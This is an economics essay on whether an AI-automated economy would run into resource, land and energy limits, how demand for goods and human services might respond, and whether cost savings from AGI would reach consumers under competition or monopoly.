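According to HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, Simon thought people would respond to a price spike by consuming less, looking for new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. He expected these responses to bring prices even lower than before the spike.

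Simon was lucky in when the bet ran, though. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, replayed it for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of these 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. He would also have won 59% of bets lasting 25 years. The 1980s were among Ehrlich's 15 worst ten-year periods. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found the two men roughly even.

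The terms of the bet favoured Ehrlich, which explains part of the difference. Suppose he bets on $200 worth of copper and $200 worth of tin, and over ten years copper doubles in price while tin halves. He gains $200 on the copper and loses $100 on the tin. If both prices return to their old levels over the next ten years, a new bet on the same terms loses him $100 on the copper and gains him $200 on the tin. He wins both times, although neither metal has become more expensive over the 20 years. His winning record is therefore compatible with prices that fluctuate a lot but have no long-term trend.

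Long price series suggest that this is roughly what happened. After inflation, the five metals cost about as much now as in 1900, even though the world mines 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. A later revision of *Non-Renewable Resources, Extraction Technology and Endogenous Growth* (Schwerhoff and Stuermer, 2015) covers 65 resources from 1700 to 2018. Most prices had no upward trend, while the quantity extracted grew more than 6,000-fold, from 3.3 million tonnes a year to 21 billion.

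Jacks's price index for 42 commodities, in *From boom to bust*, is less reassuring. It rose by 41% after inflation between 1900 and 2023, and by 47% from 1950. Schwerhoff and Stuermer give every resource the same weight, whereas Jacks weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975, so oil counts for much more than tin. Over the long run, energy has tended to become more expensive and crops cheaper. Still, a 47% rise since 1950 is about 0.5% a year, much slower than the growth of average incomes.

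Some critics doubt that prices measure scarcity. The Cato Unbound response essay *Why Malthus's Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* argues that prices reflect investors' beliefs more than physical supply, and that they depend on whether producers pay for the damage they cause. Investors' beliefs can explain a boom or a crash, but they can hardly explain a century in which mines sold 40 times as much copper at about the same price. The objection about unpaid damage is harder to answer.

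### Why mines have kept up

Metals have not become expensive, even though extraction has grown much faster than the world economy, which became about 190 times larger between 1700 and 2018. Miners kept up by learning to use poorer ore. Copper ore contained about 20% copper 5,000 years ago and contains less than 1% today.

Schwerhoff and Stuermer explain why this hasn't made copper more expensive. Poor deposits hold far more metal than rich ones, which are small and rare. Each improvement in mining technology lowers the minimum usable grade by less than the one before, but the lower the grade, the more metal each further reduction makes available. In their model these two effects cancel out, so the price stays constant while extraction grows.

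This is also why reserves are a poor guide to what is left. Reserves are only the deposits that companies can profitably mine with today's technology. The table uses Schwerhoff and Stuermer's figures to show how long four metals would last if mining stayed at recent levels or grew a hundredfold.

| Metal | Reserves at recent rates of mining | Reserves at 100 times those rates | All the metal in the Earth's crust at 100 times those rates |
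|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 40 years | 5 months | 755,000 years |
| Zinc | 18 years | 2 months | 1.7 million years |
| Tin | 17 years | 2 months | 1.3 million years |
| Gold | 17 years | 2 months | 230,000 years |

The last column shows that the crust holds enough atoms for a hundredfold increase, although nobody could mine all of it. The limit would be the cost of extraction. A miner has to process at least 100 tonnes of rock to get a tonne of copper from 1% ore, and at least 1,000 tonnes if the ore contains 0.1%, so poorer ore needs more energy and leaves more waste. Some geologists also suspect that below a certain concentration, metal atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, where they are much harder to extract. The evidence on copper doesn't settle whether such a barrier exists.

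Very fast growth would reach physical limits sooner than one would expect from the table. If copper mining grew by 30% a year, it would use up all the copper in the crust in about 64 years. An automated economy could expand for decades, but it would eventually have to recycle nearly all its metal and produce more value from each tonne.

### Land and energy in a much larger economy

The amount of land is essentially fixed, whereas miners can get more copper by digging deeper. Land could become a serious limit if solar power supplied most of the energy. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and a solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of ground on average, counting nights and cloudy days. Supplying all of today's energy this way would take about 2 million square kilometres, the size of Mexico, or 1.3% of the world's land.

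Ten times as much energy would take 13% of the world's land, which would be a huge change but a possible one. A hundred times as much would take 200 million square kilometres, more than the world's total of about 149 million. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources to keep a small share of income for a long time, but they write that land might eventually become much more valuable if people start filling the world with solar panels and robot factories.

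The calculation assumes that energy use grows as fast as output. It could grow more slowly, because electric motors waste less energy than combustion engines and a new medicine can be worth a great deal without using much energy. But robots and computers use a lot of electricity, so an economy that grows by adding more of them may not save as much energy as one that grows by writing better software. Better solar panels, solar panels in space or fusion would reduce the land needed for each unit of energy.

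Land and energy therefore don't look like obstacles to a tenfold increase in output, although they could make a hundredfold increase much harder. Even with a tenfold increase, people who owned no land would have to bid against solar farm operators to buy or rent it.

### What the AI boom has done to prices

The build-out of AI has so far made some things more expensive. Data centres need large quantities of memory chips, which phones and personal computers also use. The market research company IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

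IDC expects phone makers to ship 14% fewer phones in 2026 and another 12.6% fewer in 2027, when the average phone would cost $682 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC's forecasts have changed as the shortage developed. In August, its analysts forecast a steeper fall of 16.7% for 2026 and an average price of $581, close to the $586 that IDC forecast in December (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*).

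The rise in the average price overstates how much more any particular phone costs, because manufacturers are shipping fewer cheap phones. IDC expects them to ship about 180 million low-priced phones in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025. If those phones cost $150 each and no phone changed in price, the average would still rise from about $455 to $577, because more expensive models would make up a larger share of sales. People who can only afford a cheap phone would still be worse off, because fewer would be available.

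The average price of personal computers also rose, by about 20% in the first three quarters of 2026, and IDC expects a further 15.7% rise in 2027, according to a second Chinese report, 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026). Hunt's *Think PC prices are bad now?* (2026) reports that IDC does not expect the memory shortage to ease until late 2028.

Electricity is a more local problem. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and the International Energy Agency expects that to more than double by 2030. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that this doesn't imply a global shortage. A country can have enough power stations and still lack the lines and substations to deliver power to its data centres.

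From 2022, some housing developers in parts of West London learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Data centres had taken much of the local capacity, though population growth and the switch to electric heating and transport had also added to demand. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide generation or storage to match what they draw from the grid. A study for the legislature of Virginia, which has many data centres, found that they were paying their full costs. But it estimated that the power stations and lines needed for future demand, along with higher energy prices, could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

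### Telling a shortage from a lasting limit

A memory shortage ends when companies have built enough factories. The best evidence that new factories would end a shortage is a price far above the cost of making one more unit, together with new producers or plants on the way. Memory meets both conditions, and IDC assumes in its forecast for 2028 that supply will catch up. If prices were still as high several years after the new factories opened, there would have to be another cause, such as a scarce material or an agreement between producers to restrict supply.

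New investment doesn't bring the price down when the limit is lasting, as with land near a city. Grid connections fall between lasting and temporary limits. Engineers know how to build a power line, and robots might build one quickly, but a company also needs permits and the consent of landowners. Delays in getting these could continue after labour is no longer scarce. A ruler could remove the delays by ignoring objections, but this would harm the people who live along the route.

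Even temporary shortages can last for years. Jacks finds three complete cycles in commodity prices since 1900, each with years of unusually high prices. In the latest cycle, prices began to climb in 1996, peaked in 2010 and were close to their low point by 2023. AI could also cause one shortage after another. If a chip factory takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, a company has to start building for eight times today's demand to keep up. Each shortage would end, but buyers might face high prices for as long as demand kept growing at that pace.

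### What AI has added to supply

AI could help end such shortages sooner by finding ore, saving energy and designing better materials. Its early results are impressive as research but have had little effect on supply. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cut the energy used to cool a Google data centre by up to 40%. If cooling takes a tenth of a site's electricity, that saves up to 4% of the total, and a company can make this saving only once at each site.

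Designing materials has gone faster than making them. In 2023 a DeepMind system called GNoME predicted 380,000 stable crystals that might be useful in batteries or electronics. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. Chemists who examined the predictions said few were both new and clearly useful. A manufacturer would still have to find out whether a promising crystal was cheap to produce and durable.

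Mining is slower still. Mines have usually taken well over a decade to go from discovery to production, because the owners have to drill, raise money, get permits and build roads and power lines. KoBold Metals, an American company that uses AI to look for ore, has been exploring a large copper deposit at Mingomba in Zambia. Geologists had found the deposit before KoBold arrived, and the company hoped to produce copper there in the 2030s. AI that only analysed data would leave most of the wait for a new mine unchanged, though AI that could also do physical work might speed up the drilling and building.

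### Pollution and the limits on waste

Ecological economists, who treat the economy as part of the natural world, think that finding new supplies would solve only half the problem, because everything the economy takes in eventually becomes waste, and the air, soil and oceans can absorb only so much. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that humanity has already crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimates of how much disturbance the climate, fresh water and other natural systems can safely take.

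They expect explosive growth to overwhelm any savings that AI makes possible. If AI made factories ten times as efficient and output grew a hundredfold, the economy would use ten times as many resources as before. Efficiency can also encourage growth, because a factory that needs less energy for each product can sell it more cheaply and make more. O'Neill and colleagues note that over 80% of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive, but that most of those studies look at particular uses of AI and ignore its effect on the size of the economy.

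Heat would become a problem even if energy were clean. If fusion reactors supplied a hundred times as much energy as the world uses today, nearly all of it would end up as heat, adding about 4 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface. That is roughly the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar farms would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

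Simon's argument is much weaker for pollution than for metals. A copper shortage raises the price, which gives people a reason to use less. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges polluters more as pollution builds up. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused. He had predicted that people would be better off, and he compared the offer to betting on the state of a running track instead of the athletes' performance. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, although he could fairly say that human lives had improved in the meantime.

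Governments can limit pollution without stopping growth, as they did by agreeing to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But good substitutes for those gases were available, and governments had to force companies to use them. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on total resource use, so that greater efficiency could not lead to greater use. A cap would create a new kind of scarcity by law, and permits to use resources would become valuable. The government could sell the permits and share the money, or give them to the owners of the machines.

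## Whether demand would grow as fast as supply

How soon an automated economy would run short of land and energy depends partly on how much people would want to buy. If machines made clothes a hundred times cheaper, a household that spends $1,000 a year on clothes could buy the same amount for $10 and have $990 left for other things. If it instead bought a hundred times as many clothes, it would still spend $1,000, and its clothes would use as many resources as before.

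Economists measure how demand responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above one, people spend more in total on a good as it gets cheaper. Patel gives the example of coal in Britain about 200 years ago, a case known as the Jevons paradox. Food is different because people stop once they have eaten enough. According to Imas, about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do now, although Americans eat more than they did then.

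### Song's model of where the savings go

Song's model, from September 2026, shows what this means for the price of land and other things in fixed supply. In the simplest version, everyone is alike and starts with 10 units of the general resource and one unit of the fixed good, such as a plot of land. One unit of the resource makes A units of the machine-made good, so a person who consumes x units of that good uses x/A units of the resource and consumes the rest directly.

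Payments for land don't use up any of the resource, because they go to other people in the same economy. What people will pay for land depends on what they have left after buying machine-made goods. With the tastes that Song assumes, the price of a plot, p, equals that remainder:

p = 10 − x/A

Spending on the fixed good therefore rises only if total real spending on the machine-made good falls.

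How much of the machine-made good people want depends on ρ (rho), which measures how fast extra units lose their appeal. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a quarter of what it was if ρ is 2, to a half if ρ is 1, and to about 71% if ρ is 0.5. Consumption then follows from

10A = x + x^ρ/2

The table shows what happens when A rises from 1 to 100, which makes the machine-made good a hundred times cheaper.

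| ρ | Machine-made goods per person | Resource spent on them | Price of the fixed good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 → 44 | 3.58 → 0.44 | 6.42 → 9.56 |
| 1 | 6.7 → 667 | 6.67 → 6.67 | 3.33 → 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 → 984 | 8.54 → 9.84 | 1.46 → 0.16 |

When ρ is 2, people soon have enough of the machine-made good. They consume only 12 times as much of it, making it now takes less than a twentieth of the resource, and the price of land rises by about half. When ρ is 1, purchases of the good grow exactly as fast as its price falls, and the price of land doesn't change. When ρ is 0.5, people want 115 times as much of the good and put nearly all of the resource into making it, so they have very little left to offer for land.

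Song's model poses a problem for Musk because land becomes most expensive when people run out of things to want from machines, as he expects them to. Money would still matter, because people would use it to compete for land. The model also contradicts the claim that AI must push rents up, since rents rise only if ρ is above one.

The cheap land in the last row depends on the assumption that machine-made goods need no land. If factories, mines and solar farms competed with households for space, very high demand for machine-made goods could raise the price of land, as George argued. Song also assumes competitive pricing. The model has only one good in fixed supply, whereas high rents in a real city encourage people to build upwards. The model also leaves out rivalry over positional goods, which could keep people spending long after they were comfortable. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate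 how the model works but do not predict the price of land.

### Who would get the fixed good

A rise in the price of land hurts people less if they own some. Written out, the weighted average that gives a person's share of the fixed good, u, in Song's model is

u = (1 − δ)μ + δε

where μ is the person's share of everyone's remaining purchasing power, ε is their share of the fixed asset, and δ is the fraction of remaining spending that goes on the fixed good. If δ is a half, someone with 2% of the purchasing power and no land of their own gets the use of 1% of the land.

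People who rent land could end up with much less of it even if their incomes don't fall. Suppose one rich person and nine poor people all rent, and all spend the same fraction of their income on land. If the rich person has an income of 10 and the others have 1 each, the nine together get 9/19 of the land, or 47%. If AI raises the rich person's income to 1,000 and leaves the other incomes unchanged, the nine get 9/1,009, which is less than 1%. Each poor person's share falls from about 5% to about 0.1%, even though they may be able to buy a hundred times as many machine-made goods as before.

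Owning land would protect the other nine people. If each of the ten owned a tenth of the land and δ were a half, the nine would still use 45% of it after the rich buyer's gain. They would rent the rest of their land to the rich buyer, and the income would bring them 45% of the general resource.

The example assumes that very rich people want land in proportion to their incomes. If the rich buyer with an income of 1,000 spent only 1% of it on land while the nine renters spent 30% of theirs, the renters would get about 21% of the land.

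Dividing land equally can make access to it more or less equal, depending on how land ownership was related to money before the division. Song simulated 200 people and measured inequality in their use of land with the Gini coefficient. When the people with the most money also owned the most land, equal division cut the coefficient from 0.23 to 0.12. When people with little money owned just enough land to make up for it, equal division raised the coefficient from zero to 0.12.

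### What people did with cheaper computing

Computing offers some evidence on how demand responds when prices fall very far. A computer chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computing power has become far cheaper. Yet Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Trammell told Patel that a pessimist could restate Moore's Law as "every 18 months, the value of computation halves", because people run out of uses for it so quickly.

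The figure covers income earned by computers in business, so it does not show how much households spend on devices. Computers can also earn more even as their share of income falls. If total business income doubled while the share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, computers would earn 40% more. AI may also have ended the decline. Patel notes that an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent now than it did three years ago.

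AI services have become cheaper even faster. Companies sell them by the token, a short piece of text. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and by early 2026 customers could get a model at least as good for $0.10. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that models as capable as GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, apparently because they kept moving to better models. They also used many more tokens. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that companies' spending on direct access to AI models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025.

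It is harder to tell how much of this growth came from lower prices. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sold the same model at different prices, and found that a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use. Some of that extra use would have come from rival sellers' customers, so if every seller cut prices by 1%, total use would rise by less than 1.1%. They therefore doubt that cheaper AI makes people spend more on it in the short run. Spending might rise over several years, because firms need time to work out what to use AI for.

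More recent figures are consistent with that. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from a coding agent, a system that writes software with little supervision, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. But more capable models also take on harder jobs, and the paper's estimates of the effect of price alone ranged from slightly positive to slightly negative.

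Even strong demand would not guarantee lasting rents for the owners of computers. Song simulated an economy with 1,000 units of the general resource and a fixed stock of computers, which at first earned their owners 64 units. As technology got more out of each computer and demand stayed the same, the owners' earnings fell almost to zero. In a second simulation, computing capacity always limited how much people could consume, and the owners' earnings rose from 446 to 607.

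### Imas on services that people provide

If people did tire of machine-made goods, they could spend the savings on other people's time as well as on land. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects much of the money to go to things people prefer to get from a human, which he calls the relational sector. A doctor's job could belong to it even if AI made the diagnosis and filled in the insurance forms, as long as patients would pay more to hear the news from a person. Imas also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per cafe.

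Imas and Graelin Mandel tested the idea by asking people to bid real money for art prints. They told some bidders that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and they varied how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for an AI-made one. (Patel's interview gives a simpler version, in which the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI prints.) Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

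Bids made with real money are better evidence than survey answers, such as those in *Struggle Premium* (2026), where 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by humans. But buyers probably care more about who made a picture than about who cleaned their office, so the experiment is weak evidence about most jobs. The premium for a human-made print also fell when there were many copies. A singer could sell a recording to millions, but might earn the premium only on concerts.

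Imas's broader evidence is how spending changes as countries get richer. Workers moved from farms to factories and then to services partly because automation changed prices, and partly because richer people want different things. The economists Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated in 2021 that rising incomes explain over 75% of these shifts. The pattern also appears among American households. The richest fifth spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

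Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall. He argues only that it won't reach zero, because people in rich countries will want more human services as other things get cheaper. He is less hopeful about poor countries that rely on producing commodities for rich ones.

### Trammell on goods that don't exist yet

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, expects new inventions to absorb the money instead. His Forethought essay explains why with a formula for a person's satisfaction:

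u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services such as concerts, and N is the range of machine-made products that people have invented. Each extra unit of goods or services adds less satisfaction than the one before. Human services can add at most 1 in total, while machine-made goods can add up to N, so the formula describes someone with only a mild taste for concerts.

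If the price of each good or service equals the value of one more unit of it, people spend K·e^(−K/N) on machine-made goods and L·e^(−L) on human services. L stays at 1 in the table because the number of people does not grow.

| Quantity of machine-made goods, K | Range of products, N | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 10 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 1% |

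If the range of products stays fixed, machines end up making so much of everything that an extra unit is almost worthless, and nearly all spending goes to people. But if the range grows along with the quantity, people's share of spending falls to 1%.

Trammell thinks history looks more like the last row, because people kept inventing new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend all their extra money on singers. In the United States today, the arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and their workers' pay makes up less than 0.6%. The Forethought essay gives a similar example from the soda market. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because other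 firms kept inventing new drinks.

As a material becomes more plentiful, new uses can also increase its share of spending. Oil was once mainly a fuel for lamps. After people began using it in cars, aircraft and plastics, its share of the economy rose even as production grew a thousandfold. AI could be much more versatile than oil, and it could look for new uses for itself.

Trammell adds that human services take up customers' time, which machines can't make more of. Someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on entertainment that AI has invented. He expects that rich passengers who prefer Waymo's driverless taxis would turn down a ride with a human driver even if it were free. As the alternatives improve, people may want less paid human company, although they could also spend the hours freed from work on more of it.

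### Where the two disagree

Imas argues that craftspeople lost their jobs over the past two centuries because most households were poor when factories began to make shirts and chairs, so a cheap version mattered more to them than who had made it. On this view, buyers might care about the maker again once the cheap version costs almost nothing.

Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost nothing on human performers. That comparison leaves out most of the sector Imas has in mind, which employs nearly 50 million Americans in fields such as teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality. But many of those people have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so their number doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a human if a robot did the job equally well.

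They also disagree about what rich people's spending today shows about future demand. A billionaire who buys handmade clothes and hires a private chef is choosing among the goods of 2026. Trammell compares predicting future spending from such choices to predicting the budget of an American who earns $40,000 from that of someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. A study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which both cite, partly supports each of them. It found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make. But labour's share of income fell as the country became richer, which Trammell's Forethought essay attributes to technology creating new uses for capital.

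Both could be right about different periods. Imas describes what happens as AI makes today's goods cheap, whereas Trammell mainly asks where labour's share ends up in the long run. Workers could do well even if Trammell is right. If the economy grew a hundredfold while the share of spending on human services fell from 30% to 3%, people would still spend ten times as much on those services.

That spending would have to come from people with money. Patel points out that human workers would spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, while machines would not buy coffee from a human barista. Money would therefore keep flowing from workers to the owners of machines, and would come back only if the owners bought human services. Many rich people prefer to invest. In Patel's example, Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which builds data centres.

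Investment of this kind also makes it unlikely that the economy would shrink for lack of customers, the outcome suggested in a widely read scenario by the research firm Citrini. Sales could fall if AI moved income from workers to owners who already had everything they wanted. But Imas told Patel that output would fall only if the owners stopped buying more and also declined to invest what they saved. With profitable data centres to build, they would have little reason not to invest. Demand for chips, metal and electricity could then keep growing even if nobody wanted more consumer goods, so the prices of these resources might depend more on machine owners' plans than on households' tastes.

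### The missing data

Imas told Patel that economists lack even basic figures on how demand for different goods responds to price, and called for a "Manhattan Project for data". He wants researchers to offer people two versions of the same service, one in which machines do everything and one in which a person does a single task, and measure how much more they would pay for the second. Repeating this for many services would show whether the relational sector is large or consists mostly of art and live performance.

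Song's model suggests another test. In cities where automation makes some goods much cheaper, rents should rise if residents end up devoting fewer resources to those goods, and fall if they devote more. Researchers would have to allow for new building and for people moving in, which the model doesn't include.

Neither test would settle Trammell's side of the argument, because nobody can measure demand for products that don't exist. Patel's example is a drug, invented by AI and made by machines, that keeps people healthier the more of it they buy. Imas agreed that if such products arrived fast enough, labour's share could fall to zero, however much people liked human services. Trammell said that new products were his central prediction, but that "it could go either way".

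## Whether lower costs would reach people who own no AI

Cheaper production helps households only if sellers lower their prices or somebody gives the goods away. In the past, competition usually forced sellers to pass on most of what they saved. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers received nearly all the rest through lower prices.

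### How Nordhaus reached his estimate

Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, assumed that innovators who cut the cost of a product keep part of the saving at first, then lose it as rivals catch up. Suppose a new machine cuts the cost of a chair from $100 to $80, and its inventor keeps 7% of the saving. The price falls to $81.40, so the inventor makes an extra $1.40 per chair. If that profit shrinks by 20% a year, it is down to about 50 cents after five years and 20 cents after ten. The chair still costs $20 less to make, so buyers end up with far more than 93% of the total benefit.

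Nordhaus estimated the first-year share by comparing productivity growth with profit margins in American non-farm businesses between 1948 and 2001. In years when productivity grew one percentage point faster, margins were only about 0.4 points higher. From this he inferred that innovators kept between 5% and 10% of the saving in the first year. He could not tell from his data how fast these profits declined, so he assumed 20% a year, partly because that fitted the rate at which companies let their patents lapse. Under other assumptions, the innovators' overall share ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%.

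The share of the gains that producers keep varies widely around the average. Drug companies keep a substantial part of a new medicine's value while its patent lasts, but neither farmers nor farm equipment makers grew especially rich from rapid progress in farming.

Nordhaus also counted only profits above the normal return on an investment. If investors put $100 billion into robot factories and earn the normal return, none of that income appears in his 2.2%. His estimate is therefore compatible with owners taking most of the income from an automated economy.

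### Whether rivals could copy AGI

Nordhaus thought innovators kept so little because others imitated them, their patents expired and better products came along. He expected profits from information technology to disappear especially fast, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Competing with the Encyclopaedia Britannica once required a large staff of scholars and editors, but by 2004 some online encyclopedias were free. He was only partly right, since social media companies have kept much of the profit from their platforms.

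AI companies do copy each other. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. But rivals can do this only while the leading company sells its model's answers. The company can also keep the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, secret for as long as its security holds. An inventor who patents an invention, by contrast, has to publish it and usually loses the exclusive right to it after 20 years.

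New competitors would also find it harder to enter the market than internet start-ups did. Korinek lists computing power, data and specialised talent as barriers that could leave one company or a few in control of AGI, and perhaps of most other industries. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spending about $895 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

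Better products might not threaten the leader either, if its own AI invented them. By the time a rival had copied one model, the leader could be using the next. If the leader kept half of the saving in the first year and its share shrank by 5% a year, it would still keep about 30% after ten years, compared with less than 1% on Nordhaus's figures. Nobody knows whether AGI would be that hard to copy, but if it were, the historical average would be a poor guide.

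### What a single seller would charge

A company without rivals would usually still cut its price when its costs fell, because it could then make money from customers who had found the old price too high. Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − P units of a product at price P, and the cost of making each unit, c, falls from 60 to zero. Competing firms would charge c. A monopolist would choose the price that maximizes its profit, (P − c)(100 − P). That price is (100 + c)/2, so it falls by half as much as the cost does. In the table, buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay.

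| Market | Unit cost | Price | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 800 |
| Competition | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Monopoly | 60 | 80 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| Monopoly | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

Buyers gain 1,050 under monopoly and 4,200 under competition. The monopolist's profit rises by 2,100, twice as much as its customers gain.

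Buyers do worse if AI turns a competitive market into a monopoly. If the cost falls to zero, the price drops from 60 to 50 and buyers' surplus rises from 800 to 1,250. If the cost falls only to 30, the monopolist would like to charge 65, but the old producers can still sell at 60, so it charges slightly less than 60 and keeps nearly all of the saving. Once those producers have closed, it might be able to raise the price to 65. Buyers' surplus would then be about 610, less than the 800 they had before AI.

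The result also depends on how much more people buy as the price falls. Suppose that the price elasticity of demand, which I'll write as ε, is the same at every price and greater than one. The monopolist's best price is then

P = c × ε/(ε − 1)

If ε is 2, the price is always twice the cost. When the cost falls by 54, from 60 to 6, the price falls by 108, from 120 to 12. If ε is 1.1, the price is eleven times the cost, but it still falls by 90% when the cost falls by 90%.

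The monopolist in the table stops at 50 because its customers would take only 100 units even if the product were free. If people run out of things to want, as Musk expects, a monopolist would gain little by cutting prices further. A monopolist selling something people can't do without, such as a life-saving medicine, could keep raising the price until buyers ran out of money or a regulator stepped in.

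A monopoly therefore usually leaves buyers some of the benefit, as long as they have incomes. If half the buyers in the table lost their incomes, a monopolist with no costs would sell 25 units instead of 50 but still charge 50, because the remaining buyers could pay as much as before. If instead every buyer could pay only half as much, the monopolist would cut the price to 25 and still sell 50 units. So a monopolist has a reason to lower prices for customers who have become poorer, but not for people who have no money.

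AI might also help a seller work out the most each customer would pay. A monopolist that could charge each customer that amount would sell all 100 units, including some to poor people at very low prices. But it would collect the whole 5,000 as profit and leave its customers no better off than if they had bought nothing.

### Making things scarce on purpose

The monopolist with no costs could supply 100 units but sells only 50. It might limit sales by setting a high price, leaving machines idle or capping how much each customer can use. A real shortage can look the same from outside, so if an AI company rationed its service, a regulator would need to know whether the company had run out of computers or was holding some back.

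Patents and licences also limit supply. If AGI made inventions quickly, its controllers could patent thousands of them and replace each expired patent with one on a better version. Some protection may be necessary, because a company that spends $10 billion developing a model can't recover the money if competition pushes the price down to the cost of running it. But if AI made research much cheaper, inventors would need a smaller reward. Korinek suggests reconsidering the balance between rewarding inventors and letting everyone use what they invent.

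A controller could also refuse to serve its rivals. For example, if it sold both AI services and medicines, it could deny other drug companies its best model or charge them more than its own laboratories paid. Korinek mentions compulsory data sharing and rules that make different companies' systems work together as possible remedies. These remedies would help most if rivals could also get enough computing power.

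### Selling the AI, its products or nothing

A controller that sells AI services lets other people decide how to use them. Drug companies could rent the AI and compete with each other, which would lower the price of medicines. But the controller could still collect much of the benefit through the rent. In the example above, if AI did all the work of making a product, a monopolist could charge competing manufacturers 50 for the AI needed to make each unit. Buyers would pay 50, the same price as if the monopolist had made and sold the product itself.

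Selling access lets customers find uses the controller hasn't thought of or doesn't care about. A researcher could use the AI to work on a rare disease that no large company considers profitable to treat. Rivals can also learn from the AI's answers, which makes the controller's lead harder to keep.

A controller that keeps the AI to itself and sells only its products can still make people better off. People could buy a new medicine without using the AI that invented it. But the controller would choose which medicines to develop, and it could enter one industry after another with costs too low for any competitor to match.

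A controller might choose to sell nothing, either for political reasons or because it wanted its machines to build things for itself. Everyone else would then have to rely on what they could already produce. They could go on working and trading with each other, although the controller's demand for land and energy might raise the price of both. Competition authorities have little experience with companies that don't want to sell.

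### Prices and profits in 2025 and 2026

So far AI companies want customers, and they have quickly cut prices for abilities that are no longer new. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, so a job that cost $100 would cost $10 to $20 a year later.

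Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats a similar fall as a sign of a more competitive market, but competition explains only part of it. Gundlach and colleagues also looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host these models can't charge much more than the computers cost, so their prices mostly reflect technical progress. Those prices fell only slightly more slowly than the prices of closed models. After allowing for cheaper chips, they concluded that better methods alone cut costs about threefold a year, more than either chips or competition did. A monopolist would also have had most of those savings, and might have passed on some of them.

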